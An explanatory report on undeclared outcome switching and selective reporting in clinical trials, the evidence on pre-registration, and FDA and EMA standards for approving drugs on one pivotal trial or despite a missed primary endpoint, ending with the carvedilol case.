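| *JAMA* | 13 | 18 of 22 | 70% | 4.1 | 11 | 0 |
| *The Lancet* | 24 | 24 of 34 | 65% | 8.0 | 20 | 16 |
| *New England Journal of Medicine* (*NEJM*) | 22 | 27 of 28 | 47% | 2.9 | 20 | 0 |
| All | 67 | 74 of 97 | 55% | 5.4 | 58 | 23 |

Problems with secondary endpoints alone could call for a letter, and the average trial had 12 of them, so the 87% figure is not the share of trials with a doubtful main result. Thirteen trials (19%) left out a primary endpoint. Trials in *NEJM* did well on primary endpoints but badly on secondary ones, and the *BMJ* figures come from only three trials. The team did not assess whether the changes made the treatments look better, so its figures measure undeclared departures from the plan, not bias.

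*The Lancet* gives readers two weeks to submit a letter and took an average of 150 days to print the ones it accepted. *Annals* and the *BMJ* published theirs online immediately. Only one of the 58 articles, in the *BMJ*, received a formal correction to its outcomes.

Editors at *Annals* who disagreed with the project wrote that pre-specification "is not an altar at which to worship", because experience had taught them that planned outcomes can turn out to be wrong. An experienced trialist similarly asked, in a comment on Retraction Watch's *Top journals give mixed response to learning published trials didn't proceed*, whether Alexander Fleming should have kept quiet about penicillin because he had not planned to find it. Investigators do sometimes have good reasons to change an endpoint, and they should report an unexpected harm whether or not they planned to look for it. But the COMPare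 team had counted every declared change as correct. It objected because the articles identified only 14% of their new outcomes as new.

*Annals* also objected that registry entries are often vague or out of date, and said that it relied on protocols instead. The objection has some merit. For one trial, the team found three conflicting sets of endpoints in two registries and a protocol, all from the same period. The study of gastroenterology trials excluded 27 of 312 registered trials because their primary endpoints were too imprecise to compare. However, none of the five *Annals* trials had a public protocol from before the trial began. When the team asked for one that *Annals* had described as available on request, the drug company Gilead replied that it was confidential, so the team could not check the article against it.

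*NEJM* and *JAMA* said they lacked the space to print every outcome, although their articles included several unplanned ones. *NEJM* added that interested readers could compare the documents themselves. Few readers will spend up to seven hours doing so, and *NEJM*'s own editors had trouble with the comparison. They gave journalists a list of six supposed errors in COMPare's assessment of a hepatitis C trial, and Goldacre and colleagues rejected all six. In one case, the plan called for measuring the virus four weeks after treatment ended, but the editors had pointed to a result from the fourth week of treatment. The COMPare team acknowledged two mistakes elsewhere among the 756 discrepancies it had recorded.

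In emails that Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues put online, *NEJM* editors also wrote that they had found no "clinically meaningful discrepancies" that required a correction. They may have been right about most of the trials, but readers have to trust the judgment of editors who had already approved the article. A journal that tolerates harmless outcome switches will also find it harder to object to a misleading one.

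Twenty research teams answered the letters that the journals published. In a companion paper, Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues (2019) report that nearly all the replies contained inaccurate or problematic statements, but two of the disputes were less one-sided than that suggests. In one, a blood-pressure trial called PATHWAY-2, the investigators replied that they had publicly listed all their endpoints before unblinding the data. This is a serious defence, because the FDA's principles allow changes before unblinding. But the final report should still identify those changes, and CONSORT requires the article to declare any change made after the trial began.

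The other dispute was about how to count outcomes. COMPare counted each time point as a separate outcome, so it found 21 undeclared outcomes in one trial that measured depression and anxiety repeatedly over two years. The trial's investigators called this an exaggeration. Repeated readings on the same scales are closely related and do not give a treatment 21 independent chances to show an effect, so the average of 5.4 new outcomes per trial depends partly on the counting rule. Still, investigators who do not specify the timing in advance can emphasise whichever reading looks best.

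### Whether switching favours the treatment

If investigators dropped and added outcomes at random, their articles would depart from the registered plan but would not be biased. To find out whether the choices were random, researchers need to know what the investigators measured but did not report.

*Empirical evidence for selective reporting of outcomes in randomized trials* (Chan et al., 2004) compared the articles from 102 trials with their protocols, which two Danish ethics committees had approved in 1994 and 1995, before public registries existed. It also surveyed the investigators. In 62% of the trials, a primary endpoint had been changed, introduced or omitted. The odds of an outcome being fully reported were 2.4 times as high for measures of benefit if the result was statistically significant, and 4.7 times as high for measures of harm. If articles fully reported half of the non-significant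 benefits, odds 2.4 times as high would mean that they fully reported about 71% of the significant ones. Of 49 investigators who answered a question about unreported outcomes, 42 denied having any, despite clear evidence that they did.

Later studies found the same tendency. *Outcome Reporting Bias in Randomized Clinical Trials*, a literature review, cites a 2009 comparison in which 46 of 147 adequately registered trials (31%) had a discrepancy in the primary endpoint. The effect of the discrepancy could be judged in 23 of these trials, and in 19 it favoured a statistically significant result. In *Identifying outcome reporting bias in randomised trials on PubMed*, a survey of investigators, the most common reasons for leaving out a measure of benefit were lack of space, lack of clinical importance and lack of statistical significance. Pre-specification is meant to prevent omissions made for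 the last of these reasons.

The figure of about a third has held up across many studies. A 2015 systematic review, *Comparison of registered and published outcomes in randomized controlled trials*, covered 27 studies and found primary endpoint discrepancies in a median of 31% of trials. The much larger 2023 review combined 70 articles covering 6,314 studies, mostly clinical trials, and estimated the share at 29 to 37% for primary endpoints and 50 to 75% for secondary endpoints. Results varied widely, and a new survey could plausibly find primary endpoint discrepancies in anywhere from 10 to 68% of trials. Many of the combined articles also did not record whether investigators had declared their changes, so the estimate covers more than outcome switching in the strict sense.

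Researchers who have checked whether articles declare changes to the registered primary endpoint have found that few do. *Transparency and reporting characteristics of COVID-19 randomized controlled trials* covers 212 trials with an identifiable primary endpoint in both the registry and the article. The endpoints differed in 104 trials, and 16 articles justified the change. In *Dissemination and outcome reporting bias in clinical malaria intervention trials*, the primary endpoints in 124 of 466 articles did not match the registry at all, and only four articles gave specific reasons for a discrepancy.

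The FDA's files allow a more complete comparison because they include the failed trials. *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy* (Turner et al., 2008) compares the agency's reviews of 74 trials of 12 antidepressants, with 12,564 patients, with the published versions. The FDA had judged 38 trials positive, and 37 of those were published. Of the 36 it had judged negative or questionable, 22 were not published, 11 were published in a way that conveyed a positive result, and 3 were published with results that matched the FDA's judgment.

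A doctor who read all 51 published trials would therefore have seen 48 successes, or 94%, when the true rate across published and unpublished trials was 51%. If all 51 articles had been accurate, 37 (73%) would have looked positive. Leaving out trials thus raised the apparent success rate from 51% to 73%, and misleading articles raised it from 73% to 94%. The published data also made the drugs look 32% more effective than the full data did. *The cumulative effect of reporting and citation biases on the apparent efficacy* extends the comparison to 105 trials and reports that ten negative trials were made to look positive by omitting outcomes and swapping primary and secondary endpoints. These changes did not mislead the FDA, which had the protocols.

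Turner, Cipriani and colleagues (2022) updated the 2008 study with 30 trials of four newer antidepressants. Articles accurately reported 7 of the 15 negative trials, compared with about one in ten for the older drugs. They exaggerated the newer drugs' effect by about a fifth, down from about a third for the older drugs. In the meantime, journals had made registration a condition of publication, and a 2007 US law had required sponsors to report results. But the newer trials were also about three times as large, and all concerned a single class of drugs, so it is unclear from this comparison how much of the improvement came from the new rules.

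### Whether pre-registration changes the results

*Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) examines 55 large trials of drugs and dietary supplements for heart disease, all funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57%) found a significant benefit on the primary endpoint, compared with 2 of the 25 (8%) published from 2000 onwards. All of the later trials but none of the earlier ones were registered in ClinicalTrials.gov before publication.

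A difference this large is very unlikely to be chance. Kaplan and Irvin found that placebos were about equally common as comparators in both periods, so a change in placebo use doesn't explain it. Unpublished failures are unlikely to explain it either, since the institute's large trials nearly always appear in print. The best evidence that pre-registration mattered is that 12 of the 25 later trials found a significant benefit on some other cardiovascular measure. If the investigators had been free to present those as their main results, about half of the later trials could have looked positive, close to the earlier rate.

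However, "registered" here means registered before publication, which can be years after a trial begins. By the start dates Kaplan and Irvin list, 18 of the 25 later trials began before 2000, before the registry existed. Registration cannot have made those investigators choose their endpoints in advance, though it may have kept them from switching endpoints at the end.

Around the same time, ordinary care for heart patients improved, which leaves less for a new treatment to improve. The institute was directly involved in nearly 80% of the later trials, while outside investigators had initiated most of the earlier ones. Articles also began to report more fully what had happened to each patient.

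The endpoints changed too. Roughly half of the earlier trials used surrogates such as blood pressure or the width of an artery, compared with 4 of the 25 later ones. This shift does not explain the decline, because the decline also appears among trials that measured deaths, heart attacks and similar events. By a rough count from the published list, 7 of 14 such trials found a benefit in the earlier period and 1 of 21 in the later one. Among trials whose primary endpoint was death from any cause, three of the five earlier ones found a benefit and none of the four later ones did. Investigators have little room to redefine death, so these few trials suggest that the treatments or the patients had changed as well as the reporting. Kaplan and Irvin say that their data cannot show that registration caused the decline.

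Psychology offers a comparison within a single period. Some journals publish registered reports, which they accept or reject after reviewing the study's plan, before anyone knows the results. In *An Excess of Positive Results*, Scheel, Schijen and Lakens (2021) found that the first hypothesis was supported in 44% of 71 registered reports and 96% of 152 ordinary papers.

The 96% rate of positive results is hard to believe on its own. If every hypothesis in those papers had been true and every study had had 90% power, only 90% would have given positive results. Some kind of selection must have occurred, unless psychologists almost never test false hypotheses and almost always run very large studies. The 44% rate for registered reports is harder to interpret, because researchers may choose the new format when they doubt a hypothesis. Registered reports also make it hard for authors to switch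 hypotheses and prevent journals from rejecting papers because the results are dull. Because the format removes both sources of bias together, the difference between the two rates does not show what a registry entry would achieve by itself.

### What registration prevents and what it only reveals

A registry lets other people notice when an investigator switches endpoints, but it doesn't prevent the switch. It deters switching only if someone is likely to check and can act on what they find. This helps explain why discrepancies remain common long after registration became a condition of publication. The COMPare team checked very carefully and sent 58 letters, which led to one formal correction of outcomes.

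Journals could check for discrepancies before publication, but there is little evidence yet on how to do it. The 2023 systematic review mentions a trial in which sending peer reviewers information from the registry had no effect on discrepancies. *Discrepancy review* is a feasibility study of a more direct approach, in which a journal assigns one reviewer specifically to compare the manuscript with its registration. Registered reports and drug approval go further, because the body that decides on publication or approval has the plan in advance. With a registered report, the journal has already committed to publishing, and in drug approval, the FDA can refuse to treat an unplanned analysis as confirmatory.

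Readers can detect a switched outcome only if the plan was early, precise and public. In *Registration and reporting characteristics of trials investigating exercise therapy*, a systematic review of 94 trials of exercise after knee replacement, only 13 trials had registered before they began. Four of those reported a single primary endpoint that matched an unaltered registry entry. The other 81 trials had no advance registration to check against. Someone reading an AI developer's system card is in the same position if the developer has not published a dated plan for its tests.

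A perfect match between plan and article does not show whether the plan was good. The diabetes sponsor could register a marker that has little bearing on patients' health, compare its drug with an obsolete one, follow the plan exactly and report every result. Its article would pass the check, but doctors would still not know whether to prescribe the drug.

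## Reviewing the whole body of evidence for a drug

A sponsor can follow its plan, meet its primary endpoint and still not get approval. FDA reviewers have to decide whether they believe the result, how much the effect matters to patients and whether it justifies the drug's risks. They draw on everything known about the drug, including failed trials and studies of related drugs. They make some of these judgments after seeing the results and settle others with the sponsor before the trial starts.

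### What reviewers do with the results

The FDA receives a record for every patient as well as the sponsor's averages, so its statisticians can repeat the main analysis and try others. Suppose the invented diabetes drug beats the placebo by 0.2 points with 300 patients per group, just enough to pass. The patient records show that one clinic treated 30 patients in each group and found a difference of 1.5 points. Among the other 270 per group, the difference is only 0.06 points, with a p-value of about 0.3. Reviewers can now send inspectors to that clinic, but they should not simply delete its data, because leaving out data based on the result is also cherry-picking.

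Reviewers can also run all the analyses from which a sponsor might have picked its favourite, provided they do so to check whether the result holds in every one. When the analyses differ in their assumptions, statisticians call them sensitivity analyses. In its 2026 draft guidance, the FDA treats a result as stronger if it holds under every plausible assumption about missing data.

Reviewers also compare the primary endpoint with the other endpoints. The case for a heart drug is more convincing if the drug prevents both heart attacks and strokes than if it prevents only heart attacks, because these are distinct benefits. A second blood marker would add little evidence if it nearly always moves with the first.

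Chance can mislead reviewers when they look at subgroups, such as age groups or regions. Suppose the diabetes drug lowers the marker by 0.3 points in everyone, and reviewers divide the trial into ten regions, each with 30 patients on the drug and 30 on placebo. The drug group has about a 17% chance of doing worse than the placebo group in any one region, and about an 84% chance of doing worse in at least one of the ten. The FDA therefore asks only that results be "largely supportive" across important subgroups. A bad result in one region is weak evidence that the drug fails there, unless reviewers had a separate reason to expect it.

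Showing that a drug is safe often requires more patients than showing that it works. If the diabetes drug seriously damages the liver in one patient in a thousand, a trial that gives it to 300 people has a 26% chance of including even one such case. About 3,000 people would have to take the drug to raise that chance to 95%. The FDA can therefore ask for a larger or longer trial after the sponsor has proved that the drug works, and it can require further safety studies after approval.

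When the FDA approves a drug with a new active ingredient, US law requires it to publish its reviews, including a summary of disagreements within the review team and how the agency settled them. Outsiders can then judge the reasoning as well as the result. These reviews let researchers compare the published antidepressant trials with the FDA's own assessments. Advisory committee meetings also show the public the reasoning, but the consumer group Public Citizen complained in *FDA Approval of New Drugs* (2026), a column in the newsletter Worst Pills, Best Pills, that the agency had been avoiding public committee meetings.

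### Five groups of factors

In the draft guidance, the FDA sorts the factors that affect the strength of evidence into five groups. It gives them no numerical weights, so two careful reviewers could agree on every fact about a drug and still disagree about whether to approve it. The last column of the table lists hypothetical weaknesses for the diabetes drug.

| Group | What reviewers consider | A possible weakness |
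|---|---|---|
| Trial design | Control, randomisation, blinding, endpoint, choice of patients | The trial excluded older patients, who will be the main users |
| Trial conduct | Data quality, missed doses, dropouts, whether the blinding held | Nearly a third of patients never returned for the final blood test |
| Analysis plan | Pre-specification, error rates, planned sensitivity analyses | The plan did not cover missing readings |
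| Trial results | Size and certainty of the effect, other endpoints | The drug lowers the marker by only 0.05 points |
| Overall programme | Early trials, other pivotal trials, knowledge of the disease and of similar drugs | Another large trial found no effect |

Better results than a randomised control group are generally strong evidence that a drug works. A sponsor without such a group may compare its patients with people outside the trial, such as earlier patients whose records are available. The two groups may then differ in health, in their other treatments or in the day from which follow-up is counted. For such a comparison to be credible, the FDA wants the normal course of the disease to be well known and the patients and their other treatments to be very similar. Investigators should measure an objective endpoint in the same way and from the same starting point in both groups, and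 the effect should be too large for bias to explain fully. For example, if a tumour almost never shrinks substantially by itself, a drug that shrinks it in many patients probably works.

Poor conduct can disqualify a trial of any design. If 90 of the 300 patients on the diabetes drug had missing readings, instead of the 30 in the earlier calculation, the result would lose significance even if those patients had done only about 0.36 points worse than the rest. A difference that small is easy to believe, since they may have dropped out because the drug wasn't helping them. The FDA gives extensive dropout and failed blinding as reasons why even a randomised, placebo-controlled trial might not count towards substantial evidence.

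A well-run trial can also succeed on an effect that is too small to matter. With 5,000 patients per group, a fall of 0.05 points in the glucose marker would have a p-value of about 0.02 and pass the usual test. The FDA could still reject the effect as trivial. It cites two federal appeals court decisions, from 1986 and 1989, for its view that an effect must be clinically meaningful. No fixed minimum applies to every disease, and the agency accepts that small effects on survival or irreversible harm can be meaningful. For example, a drug that lowers the death rate from 5% to 4.5% saves one life for every 200 patients treated.

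Reviewers weigh a successful trial together with any that failed, and the size of the failed trial matters. Suppose a second trial of the diabetes drug finds no difference from the placebo. With 60 patients per group, the 95% confidence interval would extend 0.43 points in either direction, so the drug might still have a useful effect of 0.3 points. With 300 per group, the interval would extend only 0.19 points and exclude that effect. The FDA warns that a more informative failed trial, like the larger one here, could call the successful trial into question unless there is a clear and compelling explanation for the different results.

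### Two ways to rely on one trial

A sponsor with a single pivotal trial also needs confirmatory evidence. The draft guidance describes two ways to meet the legal standard, which differ in how much of the proof must come from the trial.

One sound trial may be enough if the confirmatory evidence is strong, which usually means it comes from other well-controlled trials. These may have tested the same drug in a closely related disease or a different stage of the same disease. For example, a company whose drug already works in patients with a cancer that has resisted other treatments might need only one trial to extend its use to newly diagnosed patients. The supporting trials may instead have tested other drugs of the same class. In that case, reviewers look at how many such drugs the FDA has approved, how similarly they work and how consistent their effects are. Strong evidence of either kind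 raises the prior probability that the drug works, so a single positive result is more likely to be right. If another company owns the data, the sponsor may face legal limits on using them.

Without strong confirmatory evidence, the trial has to be "highly persuasive". The FDA expects it to enrol a broad range of patients at several sites, including enough Americans, and to compare the drug with current treatment. The primary endpoint should be an outcome such as death or irreversible harm. The effect should be large enough to matter and statistically convincing, other endpoints and important subgroups should support it, and few data should be missing. If the trial meets this standard, the early-phase studies that justified running it may be enough confirmation. A second trial could be unethical after a strong result on mortality, because the control group would not receive a drug already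 shown to save lives.

The diabetes drug fits the first arrangement better, since its trial measures a glucose marker rather than death or irreversible harm. If several approved drugs work the same way and consistently lower the same marker, their trials could provide the confirmation. If the drug is the first of its kind, the sponsor will probably need a second trial. The FDA may also recommend one if the first trial left out many of the people who would take the drug, or was too small to assess safety.

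A sponsor may not need a new effectiveness trial for some changes to an approved drug. For example, if a new tablet produces blood levels of the drug similar to those from the old one, the FDA can rely on the original trials.

### When the FDA accepts more uncertainty

The legal standard is the same for every drug, but the FDA applies it more flexibly where rejecting or delaying an effective drug would do the most harm. It weighs together how severe the disease is, how rare it is and whether patients have other treatments. A fatal childhood disease with no treatment may justify more flexibility than an equally rare but milder disease with several treatments. Many patients with serious diseases have told the agency that they would accept less certainty for earlier access.

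Flexibility can mean accepting a comparison with people outside the trial, an endpoint that is harder to interpret, or weaker confirmatory evidence. If a single faulty gene causes a disease, laboratory evidence that the drug corrects the fault might support the results of one trial. Records of untreated patients might also help, by showing that the control group died about as quickly as such patients normally do. The sponsor should not use the same records both as the trial's control group and as confirmation, since that would count the evidence twice.

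The FDA may also accept a significance level above 0.025. Suppose a rare disease allows only 60 patients per group, and the drug has a real effect of 0.4 standard deviations. The trial would miss this effect about 41% of the time at 0.025, 29% at 0.05, and 18% at 0.10. But a useless drug would have a 5% chance of passing at 0.05 and a 10% chance at 0.10. For a fatal disease with no treatment, a regulator might reasonably accept that risk.

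The looser criterion must be "prespecified, justified, and agreed upon with the Agency". The FDA therefore exercises part of its judgment before the data exist, when neither side knows which threshold would let the drug through. Suppose the trial produces a p-value of 0.04. If the two sides had agreed on a level of 0.05, the drug passes, and a useless drug would have had a 5% chance of passing. If the sponsor proposes 0.05 only after seeing the result, that chance is unknown, because the sponsor might have proposed 0.10 if the p-value had been 0.08.

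*FDA Issues Revised Draft Guidance on Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness* (2026), an advisory from the law firm Arnold & Porter, interprets the draft more broadly. According to the advisory, the agency may accept a p-value above 0.025 as part of the totality of evidence, for example where the confirmatory evidence is strong. The draft's text is narrower than this. It limits looser criteria to "certain clinical circumstances", such as a severe disease without good treatments, and calls for agreement in advance. The firm itself advises sponsors to write the reasons for any flexibility into the protocol, and suggests asking the FDA for examples, which the draft lacks.

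### The single-trial default

The draft guidance followed a February 2026 announcement in the *New England Journal of Medicine* by Prasad, then the FDA's head of vaccines and biological products, and Makary, then its commissioner. They wrote that one adequate and well-controlled trial with confirmatory evidence would be the new default for approving drugs. The law already allowed this, but they thought companies were still unsure when the agency would accept it.

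They mainly argued that a second trial is only one of many ways to make a result credible. Others include a large effect, a good control group, a pre-specified hypothesis and evidence that the drug acts on its biological target. They also argued that reviewers could examine a single pivotal trial more closely. They expected cheaper development to bring a "surge" in new drugs and to weaken the case for high prices. The FDA could still require a second trial if a drug's mechanism was vague, if its endpoint was short-term or a surrogate, or if the first trial was flawed.

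Former officials objected more to how the policy was made than to relying on one trial. *Experts react to FDA's shift to single pivotal trials for most drugs* (Al-Faruque, 2026) reports that Peter Pitts, a former associate commissioner, asked what data supported the decision and whether anyone had consulted FDA staff, companies or patients. He would have expected a detailed study and a draft guidance, not a short opinion article. Robert Califf, a former commissioner, found the listed factors reasonable and pointed out that over half of approvals already rested on one trial with supporting evidence. But he thought the opinion article was too short to explain such a policy, and noted that it gave no details of the promised monitoring after approval. Richard Pazdur, who had long led the agency's cancer centre, told the *Wall Street Journal* that the change and how officials publicised it had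 contributed to his decision to leave.

Public Citizen asked whether the default was official policy or the personal view of two officials. It was also concerned about consistency. According to Worst Pills, Best Pills, the FDA approved leucovorin for a rare brain disorder in March 2026 based on published case reports and its own literature review, after rejecting or refusing to review about 20 drugs for rare diseases in the preceding eight months. If the agency applies its standards so unevenly, changing the usual number of trials will not make its decisions much more predictable.

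Prasad and Makary had anticipated the charge that they were lowering standards, and replied that many drugs the FDA approved under the two-trial default later proved unsafe or ineffective. Two trials are therefore not a guarantee, but when a drug was unlikely to work, a second success still greatly reduces the chance that the first was luck. Their stronger reply is that the quality of trials matters as well as the number. The draft guidance reflects this by requiring either strong confirmation or an unusually good trial.

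Other commentators doubted that much would change. BioSpace's *FDA's One Trial Policy Not a Revolution but a Potentially Risky Evolution* cites an analysis in which 66% of the new drugs approved by the FDA's drug centre in 2024 relied on one trial. BioCentury's *FDA's prosaic single-trial default standard* (2026) suggests that officials are enthusiastic about something the FDA already does. But a default also determines who has to make the argument. Steven Grossman, a regulatory consultant, told BioSpace that companies used to have to persuade the FDA that one trial was enough, whereas now the FDA has to tell them if it wants a second.

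Companies may still prefer two trials. Harpreet Singh, a former FDA division director, advised companies with funding and an agreed plan for two trials to continue, because the agency had recently gone back on agreements about endpoints and trial programmes. She added that in common diseases such as diabetes, even a large single trial might not show all the benefits and risks. A second trial also makes it less likely that supply failures, such as badly stored drugs, leave a company with no usable trial. Clinical Supply Leader's *The "Super-Pivotal" Trial And Clinical Supply*, a trade column, assumes a 4% chance that such a failure ruins a given trial. If the failures are independent, a company with two trials has a 0.16% chance of losing both.

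The June draft at least gave critics the official document they had asked for. The Center for Science in the Public Interest (2026), a consumer group, thanked the FDA in its comments for clarifying the rules "in part". Comments closed on 22 September, and Clinical Supply Leader still described the guidance as a draft on 3 December 2026. The guidance will not represent the agency's settled position until it is final, and even then it will not bind the agency or sponsors.

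Prasad and Makary, who wrote the default, have both left the agency. News of Prasad's departure came in March, and Makary resigned in May, before the draft appeared, so the policy has already outlasted them. According to ABC News' *Trump administration names RFK Jr. ally to lead FDA on temporary basis* (2026), Sara Brenner, a doctor and former deputy commissioner, is now acting commissioner. She replaced Kyle Diamantas, whose resignation took effect on 4 December (Bascom and Cooper, 2026, *HHS names new acting FDA commissioner*). In April 2025, Brenner told vaccine officials to delay a widely expected decision on Novavax's COVID-19 vaccine, which the FDA approved the following month with new restrictions. Public Citizen had complained that Prasad overruled career scientists on some approvals. Both cases show that the reviewers who weigh the evidence do not always make the final decision.

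### How the evidence has changed

The move towards single trials began long before 2026. *Assessment of Clinical Trials Supporting US Food and Drug Administration Approval* (Zhang, Puthumana and colleagues, 2020) examined 273 new drugs that the FDA approved for 339 uses in three periods.

| Measure | 1995–1997 | 2005–2007 | 2015–2017 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approved uses with at least two pivotal trials | 80.6% | 60.3% | 52.8% |
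| Approved uses supported only by trials without a comparison group | 4.0% | 12.7% | 17.0% |
| Approved uses with a trial of at least six months | 25.8% | 34.9% | 46.2% |
| Randomised trials, as a share of pivotal trials | 93.6% | 82.2% | 82.2% |
| Pivotal trials with a surrogate primary endpoint | 48.3% | 60.3% | 59.3% |
| Median patients per pivotal trial | 277 | 404 | 467 |

Approvals thus came to rely on fewer but larger and longer trials. Part of the change reflects the kinds of drugs that companies were developing. Cancer drugs rose from 11% to 27% of approved uses, and drugs for rare diseases from 13% to 38%. The share of drugs in special programmes for serious diseases or unmet needs rose from 35% to 64%. Outside those programmes, sponsors randomised 96% of pivotal trials in the first period and 98% in the last, so the overall fall in randomisation came from drugs in the programmes.

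Pease, Krumholz and colleagues (2017), in *Postapproval studies of drugs initially approved by the FDA*, looked for later studies that could make up for limited evidence at approval. They followed 117 drugs that the agency had approved for 123 uses between 2005 and 2012 on the basis of a single pivotal trial, surrogate endpoints or both. Over a median of 5.5 years, they found 758 later controlled studies, but none for 43 of the 123 uses. At least one later randomised, double-blind trial showed that the drug was superior on a clinical endpoint for 6 of the 33 uses approved on a single trial, 1 of the 49 approved on surrogate endpoints, and 2 of the 41 approved on a single trial with a surrogate endpoint.

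The other 114 uses are not necessarily ineffective. Many of the later studies compared the drug with another active treatment, which is harder to beat than a placebo. For drugs approved on a single trial, later studies with clinical endpoints showed superiority over a placebo in five of eight cases, but over another drug in only one of 13. Approval does not require a drug to be better than other drugs. Still, the results are discouraging for anyone who expects research after approval to supply the missing evidence. Prasad and Makary announced their default together with a plan to collect better data on drugs already on the market, and the policy depends partly on the FDA carrying out that plan.

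### The European approach

The European Medicines Agency (EMA) has accepted applications with a single pivotal trial since 2001, but on stricter stated terms. According to Clinical Supply Leader, the results must be "exceptionally compelling", with statistical evidence considerably stronger than the usual 5% threshold. In September 2026, the EMA's leaders argued against making one trial a "rigid, default position". *From Signal to Certainty*, a paper on trials in chronic lung disease, describes the EMA as placing more emphasis on replication or agreement between different sources of data.

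In practice, the two agencies may be closer than their policies suggest. RAPS, a society for regulatory professionals, reported on a study in which nearly half of the EU approvals examined rested on a single pivotal trial. Outside cancer, most of those trials were randomised, controlled and double-blind. But the EMA has been less able than the FDA to check sponsors' analyses itself. Citeline's *Amgen’s Lung Cancer Treatment And Two Orphans Among Drugs Awaiting EMA Verdict* reports that the EMA aims to receive raw trial data routinely by 2028, as the FDA already does. A sponsor planning to sell the same drug in both markets also has to plan for the stricter requirement. A single trial that just passes at the FDA's usual level could be enough in the United States if the confirmatory evidence is strong, but it would fall short of the EMA's stated standard.

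## Deciding on a drug that missed its primary endpoint

US law requires substantial evidence that a drug works, but it does not require a trial of the drug to meet its primary endpoint. When a pivotal trial fails, the sponsor can still argue that other results show that the drug works, and the FDA can agree. Pre-specification is meant to block this argument, because a sponsor can nearly always find a favourable result in a failed trial. In at least one famous case, however, the argument was right and the drug saved lives.

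Trial papers usually give two-sided p-values, which count differences in either direction, so the usual threshold for them is 0.05 instead of 0.025.

### How often regulators approve such drugs

James Johnston and colleagues examined 210 drugs that the FDA approved between 2018 and 2021. According to *Study* (Craven, 2023), a news report on their research, 21 of the drugs (10%) had missed at least one primary endpoint in a pivotal trial. Most of the 21 had met at least one other primary endpoint. Across 56 pivotal trials, they missed 27 of 74 primary endpoints.

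The FDA's most common reason for approval, cited for 13 drugs, was that the drug had succeeded in another pivotal trial. The agency cited secondary or exploratory endpoints for 10 drugs and a favourable post hoc analysis, one devised after the results were in, for 7. These counts add up to more than the 21 drugs because the agency sometimes gave several reasons for one drug. A drug with two successful trials and one failure is in a much stronger position than one whose only trial failed. HCPLive, a medical news site, lists four drugs in the weaker position, each approved on a single pivotal trial that had missed every primary endpoint. All four treat rare diseases, and three treat cancers.

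The European figure is almost the same. Siebert (2025), in *Strengthening Confidence in Drug Approval*, reported that 22 of the 232 drugs the EMA approved from 2020 to 2023 had a main study that missed its primary endpoint. For seven of the 22, that was the only main study. The research later appeared in the journal *Clinical Trials* as *Evidence supporting European Medicines Agency drug approvals (2020–2023)* (2026).

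These studies count only approved drugs, so they cannot show how a missed endpoint affects a drug's chances of approval. A conference abstract by Sacchi, Perini and colleagues, *Uncertainity in Pivotal Clinical Trials and Regulatory Outcome in Europe*, adds the unsuccessful applications from 2021 to 2025. Two of its five authors work for the drug company Roche. Nine of the 13 drugs that the EMA refused had missed a primary endpoint, as had 15 of the 37 whose sponsors withdrew their applications. Only five of 45 drugs authorised under special rules for urgent needs or unavoidably thin data had missed one.

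Based on the two European studies, perhaps half of applications for drugs that missed their primary endpoint succeed. About five or six such drugs a year won approval (22 in four years), and about five a year did not (24 in five years). This estimate is rough because the studies covered different periods and used different methods. The chance of approval after a miss must be well below half, because many companies abandon a drug after a failed trial without applying.

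### Carvedilol

Carvedilol is a beta blocker, a drug that slows the heart. In the 1990s, SmithKline Beecham tested it on people with heart failure, whose hearts pump too weakly. Four US trials enrolled 1,094 patients, and a trial in Australia and New Zealand enrolled 415. According to the drug's FDA label, exercise tolerance was the primary endpoint in three of these trials, and carvedilol did not significantly improve it in any of them. Quality of life, a primary endpoint in one trial, did not improve either. One US trial, with 366 patients, met its primary endpoint, which combined cardiovascular deaths, hospital stays and increases in heart medication. Carvedilol reduced the total by 48% (p = 0.008).

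No protocol had named death alone as an endpoint, but the investigators recorded deaths in every trial. *The effect of carvedilol on morbidity and mortality in patients with chronic heart failure* (1996) pooled the four US trials and found that 7.8% of patients died on placebo and 3.2% on carvedilol, a 65% reduction in risk. The difference was large enough that the safety monitoring board recommended stopping the trials early.

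In the trials, 31 of 398 patients on placebo died, compared with 22 of 696 on carvedilol. A simple comparison gives a p-value of about 0.0006. Even if the sponsor could have chosen from 50 outcomes, a Bonferroni correction would raise this only to about 0.03, so the result is hard to explain by chance and selective reporting. But the FDA's advisory committee recommended against approval in May 1996, as BioCentury's *Cardiovascular panel relents* (1997) recounts.

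The statisticians Lloyd Fisher and Lemuel Moyé later debated the case, with Fisher arguing for approval and Moyé against the reasoning behind it. They introduced the debate jointly in *Carvedilol and the Food and Drug Administration approval process* (Fisher and Moye, 1999). The cardiologist John Mandrola summarises Moyé's position in his Sensible Medicine essay *Can Data Just Speak for Itself?* A trial has a fixed allowance for false positives, usually 5%. The investigators had used it all on exercise tolerance, so they had none left for deaths. Fixed-sequence testing is based on the same rule.

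Mandrola gives two other heart failure drugs, vesnarinone and amlodipine, as examples of what Moyé worried about. In each case, an early trial unexpectedly found far fewer deaths on the drug, but larger trials did not confirm this result. The larger vesnarinone trial found more deaths on the higher dose than on placebo.

A commenter on Mandrola's essay objected that evidence about one outcome should not lose weight because investigators looked at another first, just as clearing one suspect does not weaken the fingerprint evidence against a second. The commenter proposed estimating, before seeing any data, how likely the drug was to affect each outcome, and then updating those estimates with the trial's results. Doing this for the carvedilol trials would have answered Moyé, but nobody did, and people who already know that deaths fell by 65% will find it hard to say how likely they would have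 thought that result beforehand.

The best argument for accepting the result was that the outcome was death, which investigators cannot redefine to suit the data. A safety board will watch deaths in any trial of seriously ill patients, so the sponsor did not have to hunt for an obscure measure. However, everyone in the trials had first tolerated two weeks on carvedilol, so the death rates excluded any early harm to people who could not take it.

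The committee met again in February 1997 and voted 8–2 in favour. By then it had the results of the Australia and New Zealand trial, in which carvedilol had again failed to improve exercise but had reduced the combined risk of death or hospitalisation by about a quarter. *More News on Carvedilol* (1997), a commentary for doctors, suggested that this trial and a reanalysis of the US data had changed the outcome. The change in membership may also have mattered. Mandrola describes the first committee as having many statisticians and the second as having more clinicians. The FDA approved the drug for heart failure later that year.

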